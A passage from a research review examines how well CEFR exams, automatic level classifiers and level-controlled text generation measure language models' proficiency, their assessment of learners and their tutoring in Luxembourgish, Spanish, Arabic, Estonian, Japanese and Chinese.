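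Multiple choice weakens the inference further. On questions with four options, a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest should score about 63%, which is close to GPT-5's score at C2. Human candidates can guess too, and exam boards can set their pass marks to allow for it. But the Luxembourgish researchers turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, so a pass mark for the original exam would not carry over. The difficulty also depends on the wrong options. In one question, the candidate must choose the form of "frozen" in a sentence about skating on ponds, and the four options differ by only a few letters. Adjective questions like this were among the hardest for the larger models, though the test had only nine such questions.

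The missing parts of the exam are a bigger problem. Reading a transcript does not require a candidate to cope with an accent, background noise or someone who talks too fast. Choosing an option does not show that a model can write a paragraph, notice that the other person has misunderstood, or rephrase something. A model might do all of these things very well, but the exams provide no direct evidence about them. The usual indirect evidence is that people who pass can generally do the rest, which may not be true of models.

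GPT-5 correctly answered 87.5% of a set of written, multiple-choice C1 Luxembourgish questions. The claim that it has a C1 level in Luxembourgish goes well beyond this result.

### Exam scores as predictors

However, a developer choosing a model may reasonably not care whether it "has" C1 proficiency, so long as the exam score predicts how well it will do the job. A score can predict performance even if we have no theory of what it means, much as Cronbach and Meehl's test could predict sweaty palms without measuring anxiety. An exam that predicted job performance would be valuable for a language like Luxembourgish, which has few other tests.

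Lothritz and Cabot checked this with two writing tasks. The models wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions of 300 Wikipedia articles. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the results for grammar and for adequacy, meaning how well they conveyed the content. The correlations with the models' average exam scores were as follows:

| | Small models (22) | Mid-sized models (15) | Large models (8) | All models (45) |
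|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Descriptions, grammar** | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| **Descriptions, adequacy** | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| **Headlines, grammar** | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| **Headlines, adequacy** | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Across all 45 models, exam scores account for only about 7% to 15% of the variation in writing scores, mainly because many mid-sized models wrote better headlines and descriptions than models with much higher exam scores. Anyone choosing a model by exam score would have rejected these mid-sized models.

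Within each size group the correlations are mostly much higher, and Lothritz, Cabot and Bernardy (2026) conclude in the published version of the study that exam performance can predict performance on other tasks in Luxembourgish. This is true only up to a point, because a developer who can afford the best models will be choosing among the large ones, and the study included only eight of these. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.78, and from −0.65 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.09. The data are compatible with exam scores predicting large models' performance on headlines very well or not at all.

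The cause of the correlations is also unclear. The mid-sized models' exam scores probably depended heavily on how well they followed formatting instructions, which would also help with headlines. General capability could also improve performance on both tasks. In the Spanish study, five open models ranked in the same order on the grammar section as on a set of English-language benchmarks, except for one swapped adjacent pair. A language exam is useful as a predictor only if it adds to what developers already know from a model's size and English scores, and neither study tested this.

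The judge is another weak point. Lothritz and Cabot checked by hand that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do the two tasks, but they did not compare its marks with those of Luxembourgish speakers. Valline and colleagues made that comparison for a different judge, GPT-5-mini, on 100 Luxembourgish texts. GPT-5-mini gave the same mark for linguistic quality as the human raters in 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.12. The three native speakers did not agree well with each other either.

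The same study provides a stronger test of the exams by giving 14 small models further training, on about 209,000 Luxembourgish questions and answers, and measuring how their results changed. Exam scores rose for 12 of them, by 5.4 points on average across all 14. Performance on five other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, improved for only nine models. The changes in exam scores and the changes on the other tasks correlate at just 0.12. One model, Ministral 3, gained 21 points on the exams and nothing on the other tasks, while the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 lost 22 points on the exams and improved slightly on the other tasks.

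Valline and colleagues suggest that the training texts, from news and Wikipedia, resembled the exams' formal language more than the untidy text in the other tasks. That is plausible, and it means the exams may still predict performance on formal text. But a developer who trains a model until it passes the exam cannot assume that its other Luxembourgish skills have improved as much. For now, the exams are a reasonable first screen for models that nobody has trained for them, provided someone reads the answers of any model that scores below chance.

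### Knowing a language and teaching it

Even a perfect predictor of a model's proficiency in Luxembourgish would be weak evidence of its ability to teach the language, since fluent speakers often cannot explain their own grammar to a beginner. Some of TELEIA's questions test knowledge closer to a teacher's, such as the technical term for how "doctor", "teacher" and "carpenter" are related in meaning, but a teacher also has to decide whether a learner needs the term.

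*L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on designing language lessons and materials, provides some evidence of the gap. The criteria that apply to every task include keeping to the learner's CEFR level, and all nine models in its first evaluation broke some of these criteria.

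## Language models assigning CEFR levels to learners' texts

Language schools often place new students by having a teacher read a page of their writing and decide what level it shows. Researchers have tried to automate this judgement for more than a decade. A system reads a learner's text and returns a CEFR level, which the researchers compare with the level a human assigned to the same text. Here the model is the examiner rather than the candidate, and the construct is the learner's writing proficiency.

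Older systems measure features of a text, such as sentence length or verb endings, and a statistical classifier learns which measurements go with which level. Newer ones use language models. Researchers may ask a model for the level, train it further on labelled texts (fine-tuning), or train a small predictor, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text.

### Where the human labels come from

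*UniversalCEFR* (Imperial, Barayan et al., 2025) brings together 505,807 labelled texts from 26 corpora in 13 languages. One corpus of English learners' writing, EFCAMDAT, supplies 406,062 of them, or 80%. Learners wrote the texts in 12 of the corpora. The label means something different in the other 14, which contain material for learners to read. A B1 article is one that a B1 learner can understand, and most people can read harder texts than they can write.

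To qualify for the collection, a corpus needed labels that experts had produced or validated. In practice this covers very different procedures, as the descriptions by Imperial and colleagues and by Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show:

| Corpus | Language | Source of the level |
|---|---|---|
| CEFR-ASAG | English | Rounded average of three raters |
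| ZAEBUC | Arabic | Rounded average of three raters |
| ICLE500 | English | Crowd of judges compared essays in pairs; researchers converted the ranking to levels |
| MERLIN | Czech, German, Italian | Experts rated texts from standardised exams |
| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | Level of the course the learner attended |
| ELLE | Estonian | Not stated in the dataset |
| EFCAMDAT | English | No information about annotators |

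Three raters who read an essay judge the essay itself. A course label records the level at which a school placed the learner, perhaps because of their speaking, and it doesn't change with how well they write that day. A ranking orders essays from best to worst, but someone still has to decide where B1 ends and B2 begins.

Nearly half the corpora lack information about the annotators and how well they agreed. Where information exists, it can conflict. For ICLE500, Imperial and colleagues list 28 annotators and learners with 26 first languages, while Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan describe 37 judges and only French-speaking learners. The agreement figures are also hard to compare. CEFR-ASAG has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, which indicates good agreement. ICLE500 has a "Rasch" kappa of −0.02, which probably doesn't indicate poor agreement, because in a Rasch analysis a value near 0 means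 that raters agreed about as often as the model predicts.

Two experts can apply the same scheme differently. In CEFR-SP, a corpus of English sentences, two annotators labelled every sentence, and their labels correlate at about 0.75. In *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities*, Matsumura and Arase (2026) report that one annotator put 773 of the 13,990 sentences they used for training at C1 or C2, while the other put 1,642 there. The correlation doesn't capture this kind of difference, since it would be perfect even if one annotator always chose one level higher than the other.

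### High scores on familiar corpora

Researchers usually train a system on most of a corpus and test it on the rest. The best system Imperial and colleagues tested this way, a fine-tuned multilingual model called XLM-R, averaged an F1 score of 62.8% across the 13 languages. (F1 combines the share of a system's B1 labels that are right with the share of real B1 texts it finds, and likewise for the other levels.) Always guessing the most common level would score 19.3%.

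The scores behind the average vary widely. XLM-R scored 29% on Portuguese learners' paragraphs, 98% on Spanish documents and 100% on 200 English paragraphs, nearly all of which must have come from EFCAMDAT. The perfect score is the most worrying, because human raters would be very unlikely to agree on 200 texts in a row. The paragraphs probably contain some clue to the label besides the quality of the English, such as the assignment the learner was answering.

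In *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models*, Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling (2025) tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on 150 German texts, 25 from each level. With a simple instruction in English, the model labelled 23.3% of the texts correctly and put 46 of the 50 A1 and A2 texts at B1. A German instruction with an example of each level raised accuracy to 59.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 76.7%. The fine-tuned model's errors were all off by one level, which Ahlers and colleagues regard as evidence of a good understanding of the scale.

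However, a text's source in this dataset is nearly enough to identify its level. No existing corpus had enough A1 texts, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 122 of the 179. Their prompt asked for texts written for people at A1 rather than by them, and for about 600 words, far more than a beginner would normally write. All the A2 and B1 texts came from MERLIN. All but four of the 196 C2 texts came from Falko, a corpus of essays and summaries by advanced learners and native speakers. The level of each Falko essay came from the writer's score on a separate language test, so it describes the writer more than the essay.

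If the test texts came from these sources in the same proportions as the whole dataset, a system that recognised only a text's source and guessed the most likely level would be right about 46% of the time. The fine-tuned model did much better, at 76.7%, so it must also have used something else. But it is unclear from this score how much of its success came from judging the German, and Ahlers and colleagues did not test it on texts from other sources.

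Matsumura and Arase developed a training method for several languages and text lengths. It first trains a model to represent texts at the same level similarly, then trains a classifier, giving more weight to rarer levels and harder cases. The method's F1 score, averaged equally across levels, was 0.847 on CEFR-SP and 0.728 on documents from UniversalCEFR, compared with 0.718 for ordinary training on those documents. On CEFR-SP, where a prediction counted as correct if it matched either annotator, almost all errors were between neighbouring levels.

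Matsumura and Arase conclude that their method generalises well across languages and text lengths. But the training and test texts came from the same pool, so the results show only that it works on several languages in its training data. When they plotted the model's representations of UniversalCEFR texts, they found many separate clusters, some mostly of one level, instead of one progression from A1 to C. Such clusters would be expected if the model partly sorted texts by language or corpus, but Matsumura and Arase did not check this.

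### Withholding a whole corpus

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested predictors on corpora not used to train them. They ran 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages through seven embedding models, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The models had between 0.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's activations at every fifth layer and trained the predictors, called probes, to predict each text's CEFR level from them. They merged C1 and C2 because C2 texts were scarce.

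The study used five types of probe. Some assume that proficiency increases along a straight line in the activations, and others allow for curves or separate clusters, so a failure to find proficiency would not depend on one assumption about how it is represented. The baseline was a classifier that received only each text's total length, average sentence length and average word length.

In the first experiment, the probes trained on 80% of the texts from all nine corpora, and the researchers tested them on the other 20%. In the second, the researchers withheld one corpus entirely, trained the probes on the other eight, tested them on the withheld one, and repeated this for each corpus. The results are in quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

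| | Familiar corpora | Unseen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Probes (mean)** | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| **Baseline** | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| **Probes' advantage** | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' mean fell by about 35%. The 37.9% given in the paper's text does not follow from these means. Averaging the paper's results for the seven models gives a slightly lower mean for unseen corpora, about 0.36, which would cut the advantage over the baseline to about 0.02. Either way, the probes lost most of their advantage over counting words and letters. For two of the seven models, the average probe did worse than the baseline.

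Larger models did not solve the problem of weaker performance on unseen corpora. The best probe on familiar corpora used a model with eight billion parameters and scored 0.740, while the best on unseen corpora used a model with 0.6 billion and scored 0.520. The best layer and type of probe also changed erratically on unseen corpora, so a developer would have little basis for choosing either in advance.

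### How topic, language and prompt give away the level

Language exams set different writing topics at different levels. *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (Allkivi, 2026) uses texts from the Estonian state exams. At A2, candidates write at least 30 words, such as a message asking an acquaintance for help or an account of a trip. At C1, they write an argument of 220 to 260 words on a subject such as waste sorting. The study assigns each text the level of its exam if the text earned at least 60% of the marks. A system could therefore sort these texts fairly well by their length, or by looking for words about waste, without judging the Estonian.

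An Estonian classifier from 2014 reached 79% accuracy, but Allkivi points out that some of its most useful features depended on the task, such as the number of second-person verb forms, which are common in letters.

A text's language can also indicate its level, because the corpora cover different parts of the scale. All but two of the 806 Italian texts in the cross-corpus experiment are at B1 or below, while ICLE500 has only one text below B1. A system that labelled every Italian text A2, every ICLE500 text B2 and everything else B1 would have a QWK of about 0.23 on the nine corpora together, but exactly 0 within any single corpus.

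These clues are construct-irrelevant, but using them raises a system's score on held-out texts, because they are just as common there as in the training texts. When the corpus changes, they disappear or indicate the wrong level.

Changing only the language seems to reduce a classifier's performance less. Vajjala and Rama (2018), in *Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification*, proposed a common classifier for all languages because the CEFR is not specific to any of them. They trained one on sequences of word classes in German texts and tested it on Italian, where it had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on Italian. A similar test on Czech also produced a modest drop. But all three sets of texts came from the MERLIN corpus, so they had the same rating scheme and similar exam tasks, whereas the more recent experiment changed these as well as the language.

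### Bad predictors or inconsistent labels

The probes may have learned something about proficiency even though they performed worse on unseen corpora. The labels mean different things in different corpora, so even a model that had learned one group of raters' standards perfectly would disagree with stricter or more lenient raters.

This effect could be large. Of the 209 Arabic essays in ZAEBUC, 191 are at B1 or B2. If a system ranked all 209 exactly as the raters did but placed each one a level lower, its QWK would be only 0.46. One of the models did worst on the Arabic and Estonian corpora in its final layer, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan warn that such systems could disadvantage learners of languages outside the Indo-European family. The warning is reasonable, but with only one corpus for each of these languages, the weaker results could also be due to the labels or the narrow range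 of levels.

The baseline provides some evidence that inconsistent labels do not fully explain the drop in scores. Its score fell by 25% and the probes' by 35%, although both faced the same changes in labelling. The probes had apparently also learned things that did not carry over, which Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think were mainly features of the corpora, such as language and topic.

A better test would have one panel of raters re-mark a sample from every corpus. If the probes agreed with the panel on corpora they had not seen, the old labels would be the main problem. Researchers could also collect answers to the same question from learners at every level, so that the topic could not reveal the level. Until someone does this, high accuracy within one corpus is weak evidence that a system has learned the construct, because a system could do just as well by learning features specific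 to that corpus.

### Applying the descriptors directly

A model that could apply the CEFR descriptors as a trained rater does would not need to learn from a corpus. Benedetto, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing How Accurately Large Language Models Encode and Apply the Common European Framework*, tested five models on tasks involving the framework. The tasks were difficult for all five, and their results were often too poor for educational use. Benedetto and colleagues suggest that the models may have some knowledge of the CEFR without really using it in practical tasks.

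Adding CEFR descriptors to the prompt does not reliably improve a model's scores. When Imperial and colleagues added the English-language descriptors for writing, the average score of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 38.8% to 43.2%, but that of the older Gemma 1 fell slightly. In *A Benchmark Study of Multi-Granular CEFR Level Assessment*, Matsumura and Arase trained six models to classify English reading texts, with and without a prompt containing CEFR descriptors, and five scored lower with the prompt.

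The models in these two prompting experiments had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Researchers could test these stronger models on the same nine corpora without first training them on any of the nine. The test would need to include some unpublished texts, because UniversalCEFR has been openly available since 2025 and its labels may be in the models' training data.

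### When the test population stays fixed

Many institutions do not need a general measure of proficiency. An exam board that sets similar tasks every year, for similar candidates and under the same marking rules, mainly needs a system that agrees with its own examiners. In Kane's terms, the universe of generalisation is narrow, so held-back texts from the same exam are the right evidence. The essay-scoring research reviewed by Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan supports this. In one study, probes reached a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.67 on essay questions they had not been trained on, when all the writers were American students from similar backgrounds.

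Allkivi studied classifiers that assign CEFR levels, using 720 texts written mostly by Russian-speaking learners for Estonian exams between 2017 and 2020. Before training the classifiers, Allkivi looked for features that rose or fell steadily with level and varied little between types of text, such as letters and narratives. Classifiers limited to these features were about as accurate as classifiers that could use any feature, and their accuracy varied less between types of text. The best classifiers correctly classified about 90% of 120 held-back texts. However, this method cannot remove every clue that text type gives about level. All the C1 texts were arguments, so Allkivi could not check how the features behaved in a C1 letter.

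Even within a single population of exam candidates, writing changes slowly over time. On 398 texts from the 2010 exams, accuracy was about 80% with some sets of features. After 2010, candidates' writing became more complex, and the exam board revised the C1 tasks and marking instructions in 2017. A board using such a system would need examiners to keep marking a sample of texts each year, to notice when the system's levels start to match theirs less often.

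The stakes of the assessment also matter. The Estonian classifiers now give feedback on a free learning platform, where a wrong level does little harm, and Allkivi says they are not directly suitable for scoring specific exam tasks. If a certificate or a job depended on the result, candidates would have a reason to find out which features raise the score. A system that relies partly on length would no longer be reliable once candidates learned to pad their answers.

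People can also unintentionally use a system on texts unlike those it was developed on. Ahlers and colleagues suggest using their German classifier to label or check large volumes of generated text. People wrote all its training texts except the A1 texts by Claude, so its accuracy on that mixture is weak evidence of how well it would judge a model's attempt at a B1 text.

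## Language models writing at a requested CEFR level

An AI tutor that has correctly placed a learner at A1 still has to write replies that an A1 learner can follow. The usual theoretical reason is the linguist Stephen Krashen's Input Hypothesis, which holds that people acquire a language from input they can understand that is slightly above their current level. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) also cites findings that readers need to know 95–98% of the words in a text to read it fluently, which means at most about one unknown word in 20.

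A tutor also has to stay at the right level for a whole conversation, on topics the learner may choose. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to write at a given level and then measuring properties of the text, such as word and sentence length. Only a few have shown the text to learners.

### Alignment drift in Spanish conversations

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, simulated 360 conversations between a tutor and a student. The same language model played both parts, with a separate chat history for each. They used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For each model, they ran 30 conversations with the tutor prompted to write at A1, 30 at B1 and 30 at C1. Every conversation began with "Hola" from the student and lasted nine turns.

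The tutor's prompt told it to act as a natural conversation partner, correct mistakes, keep to Spanish and limit its grammar and vocabulary to the level. It also included the CEFR's short summary of what a learner at that level can do. The student's prompt said only that it was learning Spanish, without giving a level.

The researchers took six measurements of the tutor's messages. Three were scores from Spanish readability formulas, which combine word length and sentence length. The others were message length, the average distance between grammatically linked words, and surprisal, which is the improbability another language model assigns to the text.

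The prompts had the intended effect on readability, with A1 messages the easiest and C1 messages the hardest on all three formulas. Higher scores on the Fernández Huerta formula mean easier text. Depending on the model, B1 messages averaged 4 to 9 points below A1 messages on this formula, and C1 messages averaged 12 to 17 points below A1 messages. The levels differed less clearly in grammatical distance and surprisal.

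Over the nine turns, however, the averages for the three levels moved closer together, and messages generally became longer and harder to read. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift, a model's tendency to return to its unconstrained behaviour as a conversation goes on. They conclude that prompting alone may be too fragile for long tutoring sessions.

The study's statistical tests compared the levels across whole conversations and did not test whether the gaps between them narrowed, so the evidence for drift is the pattern in the turn-by-turn averages. A bigger weakness is that the simulated student had no set level, so a tutor prompted for A1 may have adapted to a partner who wrote fluent Spanish. The C1 messages may also have been too easy from the start, since even the hardest averages, around 70 on the Fernández Huerta formula, correspond to texts for Spanish schoolchildren.

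### Repeating and reducing the drift

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) found the same drift with real learners and a model six times as large as the largest in the Spanish study. Six university students of Japanese, most at about A1 or A2, talked to Qwen2.5-72B through a voice interface that also displayed the text. After each turn, they marked the words they did not understand and said whether they followed the overall meaning.

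Each student had one six-turn conversation under each of four methods. Two used prompts, one simple and one with a detailed description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 expressions the learner knew. In the third, the model wrote five replies and the system chose the one with the fewest difficult words. In the fourth, called FUDGE, a small classifier estimated which of the most likely next words would lead to a sentence at the right level, and the system gave those words more weight.

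| Method | Turns understood | Words not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% |

With prompts alone, the conversations became harder as they went on, but with FUDGE the share of difficult words stayed low. The fluency of a simulated student therefore cannot fully explain drift. With only six students, the size of FUDGE's advantage is uncertain.

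Better prompting also helps. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini to continue English conversations at a given CEFR level. They used a classifier to estimate the level of each earlier turn, then inserted an instruction before that turn requesting that level, so that every earlier instruction appeared to have been followed. Without example conversations, this reduced the typical error from about 1.3 CEFR levels to 0.9, and with four examples the error fell to about 0.7. But the same classifier supplied the labels and scored the replies, and CEFR classifiers can be much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

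Drift may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that in other kinds of long interaction, models' departures from their instructions levelled off and reminders reduced them. A developer could easily repeat the requested CEFR level in every turn.

Models struggle to write at the lowest levels even outside conversation. Jeong and colleagues asked several models to rewrite Wikipedia articles using only words at or below a given level. At A1, only 45.1% of the content words in GPT-5.2's English versions were on the A1 list. The models averaged 42.6%, compared with 20.2% in the original articles. At the lowest Korean level, they averaged 29.8%, compared with 19.5% in the originals.

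This was a harsh test because the prompt did not allow the models to omit anything or change the number of sentences, whereas a teacher adapting an encyclopaedia article for beginners would leave most of it out. The percentages are not comparable with the 95% that readers need, because they exclude easy function words such as "the". Jeong and colleagues counted words missing from their lists as too difficult, while Jin and colleagues' automatic measure counts them as understood. A rare word missing from both studies' lists would therefore make a text look harder in the first study and easier in the second.

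### Arabic essays and their target profiles

Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, compared generated Arabic essays with a detailed profile of each CEFR level. They first linked the CEFR to Taha-19, a 19-level scale of reading difficulty designed for Arabic. They used an existing model to estimate the Taha level of every sentence in 3,428 essays that already had CEFR labels, then averaged the results. The essays' CEFR and Taha levels had a rank correlation of 0.84.

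They also measured about 40 features of these essays, including word and sentence length, the number of different words, counts of nouns and verbs, and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree. They used each level's averages as its target profile. But only 208 of the essays came from students. The other 94% were synthetic, including every essay at A1 and C2, so at those two levels the study compared machine-written essays with other machine-written essays.

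GPT-4o then wrote essays on set topics under five kinds of prompt. The table shows how similar the essays were to the target profiles. A value of 1 means an essay's features were above and below average in the same pattern as the target, and −1 means the opposite pattern.

| Prompt | All levels and features | B1 only | Taha level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 0.10 | 0.76 (B1 and B2 together) | 0.26 |
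| CEFR level only | 0.74 | −0.22 | 0.83 |
| Target sentence structure | 0.91 | −0.23 | 0.99 |
| Level and vocabulary | 0.65 | −0.56 | 0.93 |
| Vocabulary and structure | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The prompt about sentence structure produced the best results, although the abstract says vocabulary constraints did. Requiring particular words lowered the overall similarity, perhaps because the model built sentences around them. The sentence-structure prompt had an advantage, since it stated tree depths from the profiles that the researchers then used for scoring.

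The 0.99 for Taha level does not mean that the essays were almost exactly at their target levels. Cosine similarity, the statistic used here, compares patterns and ignores their size. The first row below gives the average Taha levels of the reference essays. The second is an invented case in which a model's essays follow the same pattern but vary only half as much:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
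|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference essays** | 7.61 | 9.26 | 11.03 | 11.81 | 12.78 | 12.93 |
| **Invented model** | 9.26 | 10.08 | 10.97 | 11.36 | 11.84 | 11.92 |

The invented model would score a perfect 1, although its A1 essays are as hard as the A2 references and its C2 essays are about as hard as the B2 ones. The negative values at B1 may instead understate how close the essays are to the references. Rabih and colleagues explain that GPT-4o's B1 essays were too close to B2. Because B1 is near the middle of the scale, even a small shift can move many features from just below average to just above it and make the similarity negative. Reporting the average error in Taha levels would have avoided both problems.

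### Six measures as a definition of the CEFR

Most of these studies use text measures as evidence of a CEFR level, but *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, 2026) uses them to define the levels. Its ontology, a set of formal definitions from which a program can draw conclusions, makes each step of the operationalisation unusually easy to inspect.

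They started with about 1,500 news texts that experts had labelled by level and calculated 44 features for each. A decision tree, which sorts texts by asking a series of questions about such numbers, selected six:

- three readability formulas (Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and Coleman-Liau)
- average word length
- the variety of vocabulary
- the proportion of pronouns.

The tree's rules then became the definitions of the levels, so a text counts as B1 if its six numbers satisfy the B1 rules, regardless of its content. Four of the six measures depend mainly on word or sentence length, so they overlap heavily, and none shows whether a reader could follow the meaning.

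The tree matched the experts' labels only 66% of the time. The researchers still used its rules to label sentences and lines of dialogue, trained seven language models on the labeled text, and scored the models' output with the same rules. Even if a model followed the rules perfectly, experts would often label its writing differently. The rules were also derived from news articles, so they may work worse on short replies.

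The models did not follow the rules closely. After training, they produced the requested level 19% to 26% of the time, compared with 17% for choosing at random among six levels. Their average error was between 1.2 and 1.8 levels. If each level was requested equally often, a model that always wrote at B1 would have an average error of 1.5 levels, lower than four of the seven models.

The system chooses the level by assuming that people can understand language as advanced as what they can produce. It therefore replies at the highest level the user has shown so far and never lowers it. The assumption is usually safe, but a learner who copied one difficult sentence from a website would get difficult replies from then on. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs an evaluation with people.

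### A text's properties and a learner's abilities

All of these measures share a validity problem because they describe a text, whereas the CEFR descriptors describe a person. *Evaluating text suitability for EAP*, a British Council publication on choosing texts for tests of academic English, points out that the CEFR does not describe text complexity at each level in enough detail for that purpose. A "B1" label on a text is therefore a prediction about what B1 learners can understand.

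Two invented sentences show how badly a formula can predict this:

1. He bought the farm last May.
2. My sister studies biology at university.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade at which a text is suitable:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Both sentences have six words. The first has one syllable per word and gets a grade of −1.5, suitable for a child who has not started school. The second has 2.5 syllables per word and gets 16.3, roughly the end of a university degree. A beginner may know every word of the first sentence and still misunderstand it, because "bought the farm" is American slang for "died", while a Spanish-speaking beginner will recognise "biology" and "university" in the second. The idiom would also count as easy under a vocabulary list, because all its words are common.

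The formula's designers intended it for longer passages, where some of these errors average out. A tutor's reply may be only a sentence or two. The formula also does not measure the other person's behaviour, but in the CEFR's A1 summary the learner can interact simply "provided the other person talks slowly and clearly and is prepared to help".

A measure can change its meaning when researchers borrow it from another field. In the Spanish study, A1 messages tended to have the highest surprisal. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan treated this order as expected because earlier research had found that surprisal falls as learners' own writing improves. In research on reading, however, higher surprisal is a sign of harder text. The high surprisal of the A1 messages could therefore mean that they resembled beginners' writing or that they were the hardest for beginners to read.

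### What real readers would add

Text measures are still useful because they cost almost nothing to run, give the same result every time, and can cover hundreds of conversations that no group of learners would have time to read. They also predict human labels to some extent. In *Aligning linguistic complexity with the difficulty of English texts for L2 learners*, a model using 24 text features identified the exact CEFR level of 62.6% of texts and the correct broad band (A, B or C) of 82.6%. It did better than a model based on three readability formulas.

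These measures are most convincing when used to compare texts. If the A1 and C1 messages become more alike on several measures, the prompt is probably losing its effect, whatever the messages' true levels are. This evidence for alignment drift does not depend on a score of 90 meaning B1.

Human judges can check more than a formula does. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluators checked grammar manually and placed 45 of 60 simplified texts at their target level. But a judge's opinion, including any verdict on L2-Bench's criterion about keeping to the learner's level, is only a prediction of what learners will understand.

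Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested such predictions on 638 adults, 278 of whom had learned English as an additional language. They read news paragraphs in either the original version or one simplified by experienced language teachers. The researchers checked whether the paragraphs and sentences whose readability scores improved most also became the easiest to read, as measured by how long readers looked at words, how many they skipped and how often they went back. Readability formulas, two commercial systems and ratings by models including GPT-5 were poor predictors. Simple properties of words, such as their length, frequency and surprisal, generally did better.

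Eye movements show how easily people read, not whether they understand. Jin and colleagues measured understanding more directly by asking learners. In their study, a Japanese readability formula had almost no correlation with whether learners followed a turn (−0.17). The share of unknown words correlated strongly (0.78), but the learners had marked those words themselves, so the result does not show that a program with a word list could predict their understanding equally well.

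A stronger test would use learners whose reading levels had been established by an independent exam. They would read replies that a model wrote for A1, B1 and C1 at early and late points in a conversation. They would say whether they understood each reply and also answer questions about it, since a learner who takes "bought the farm" literally may sincerely report having understood. The results would show whether drift makes replies too hard for the intended learners, and which text measures developers could reasonably use instead of further tests with readers.

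## Standards for teachers of Chinese turned into benchmarks

Language teachers do more than reply at the right level, and two benchmarks for Chinese test other parts of their work using material written for teachers. In CLTE (Chinese Language Teaching Evaluation), models answer questions from teachers' examinations and write short explanations for a simulated student. CPG-EVAL (Chinese Pedagogical Grammar Evaluation) tests whether models recognise the grammar points in a teaching syllabus.

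### The professional standards

The current standard is the International Society for Chinese Language Teaching's *Professional Competence Standards for International Chinese Language Teachers* (2022). It applies to anyone who teaches Chinese as a second language, in China, abroad or online. A centre of China's Ministry of Education drafted it with 27 universities, associations and companies in 13 countries. The society's standards committee operates under Chinese Testing International (CTI), according to CTI's *Standards and Certifications*. CTI also runs the certificate exam for teachers and developed the grammar manual behind CPG-EVAL, so both benchmarks depend partly on CTI's view of what teachers need.

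The standard has 16 indicators in five areas: professional beliefs, knowledge, skills, practice and development. Much of it would be familiar to users of the Eaquals Framework, including lesson planning, classroom management, assessment and reflection on one's own teaching. It also has three levels. Elementary teachers are qualified novices, intermediate teachers have substantial experience, and advanced teachers can guide teachers at the other two levels.

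The Chinese standard differs most clearly from the Eaquals Framework on culture. One of its 16 indicators is knowledge of Chinese culture and "national conditions". Teachers should be able to introduce China's history, philosophy and customs, as well as its politics, economy and technology, where these come up in lessons. The Eaquals Framework has a sub-section on handling cultural issues but none about a particular country. The previous Chinese standard, from 2012, went further. It expected teachers to explain and spread Chinese culture and to use traditional arts in their teaching, according to the Confucius Institute Headquarters' *Examination Syllabus for the International Chinese Teacher Certificate* (2014).

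The Chinese standard is also specific to one language, with separate descriptors for teaching sounds, words, grammar and characters. It includes rules for awarding a certificate at each level, whereas the Eaquals phases are mainly a guide for self-assessment, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. That makes it look more like a measuring scale, although the document reports no study of which descriptors teachers find harder.

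### Examination questions for models

In *Can Large Language Models Be Good Language Teachers?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) present CLTE as an evaluation against international standards for teachers of Chinese. They collected questions from existing exams and textbooks instead of writing them for each indicator, so the benchmark's link to the standards depends on what the original examiners chose to ask.

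The first part of CLTE tests basic knowledge with 1,200 multiple-choice questions on 32 subtopics. Most come from past and mock entrance exams for master's courses in teaching Chinese. Those exams select people who want to train as teachers. One university's *Foundations of International Chinese Language Education: 2025 Examination Syllabus* covers basic concepts in education and psychology, along with Chinese and foreign literature and culture.

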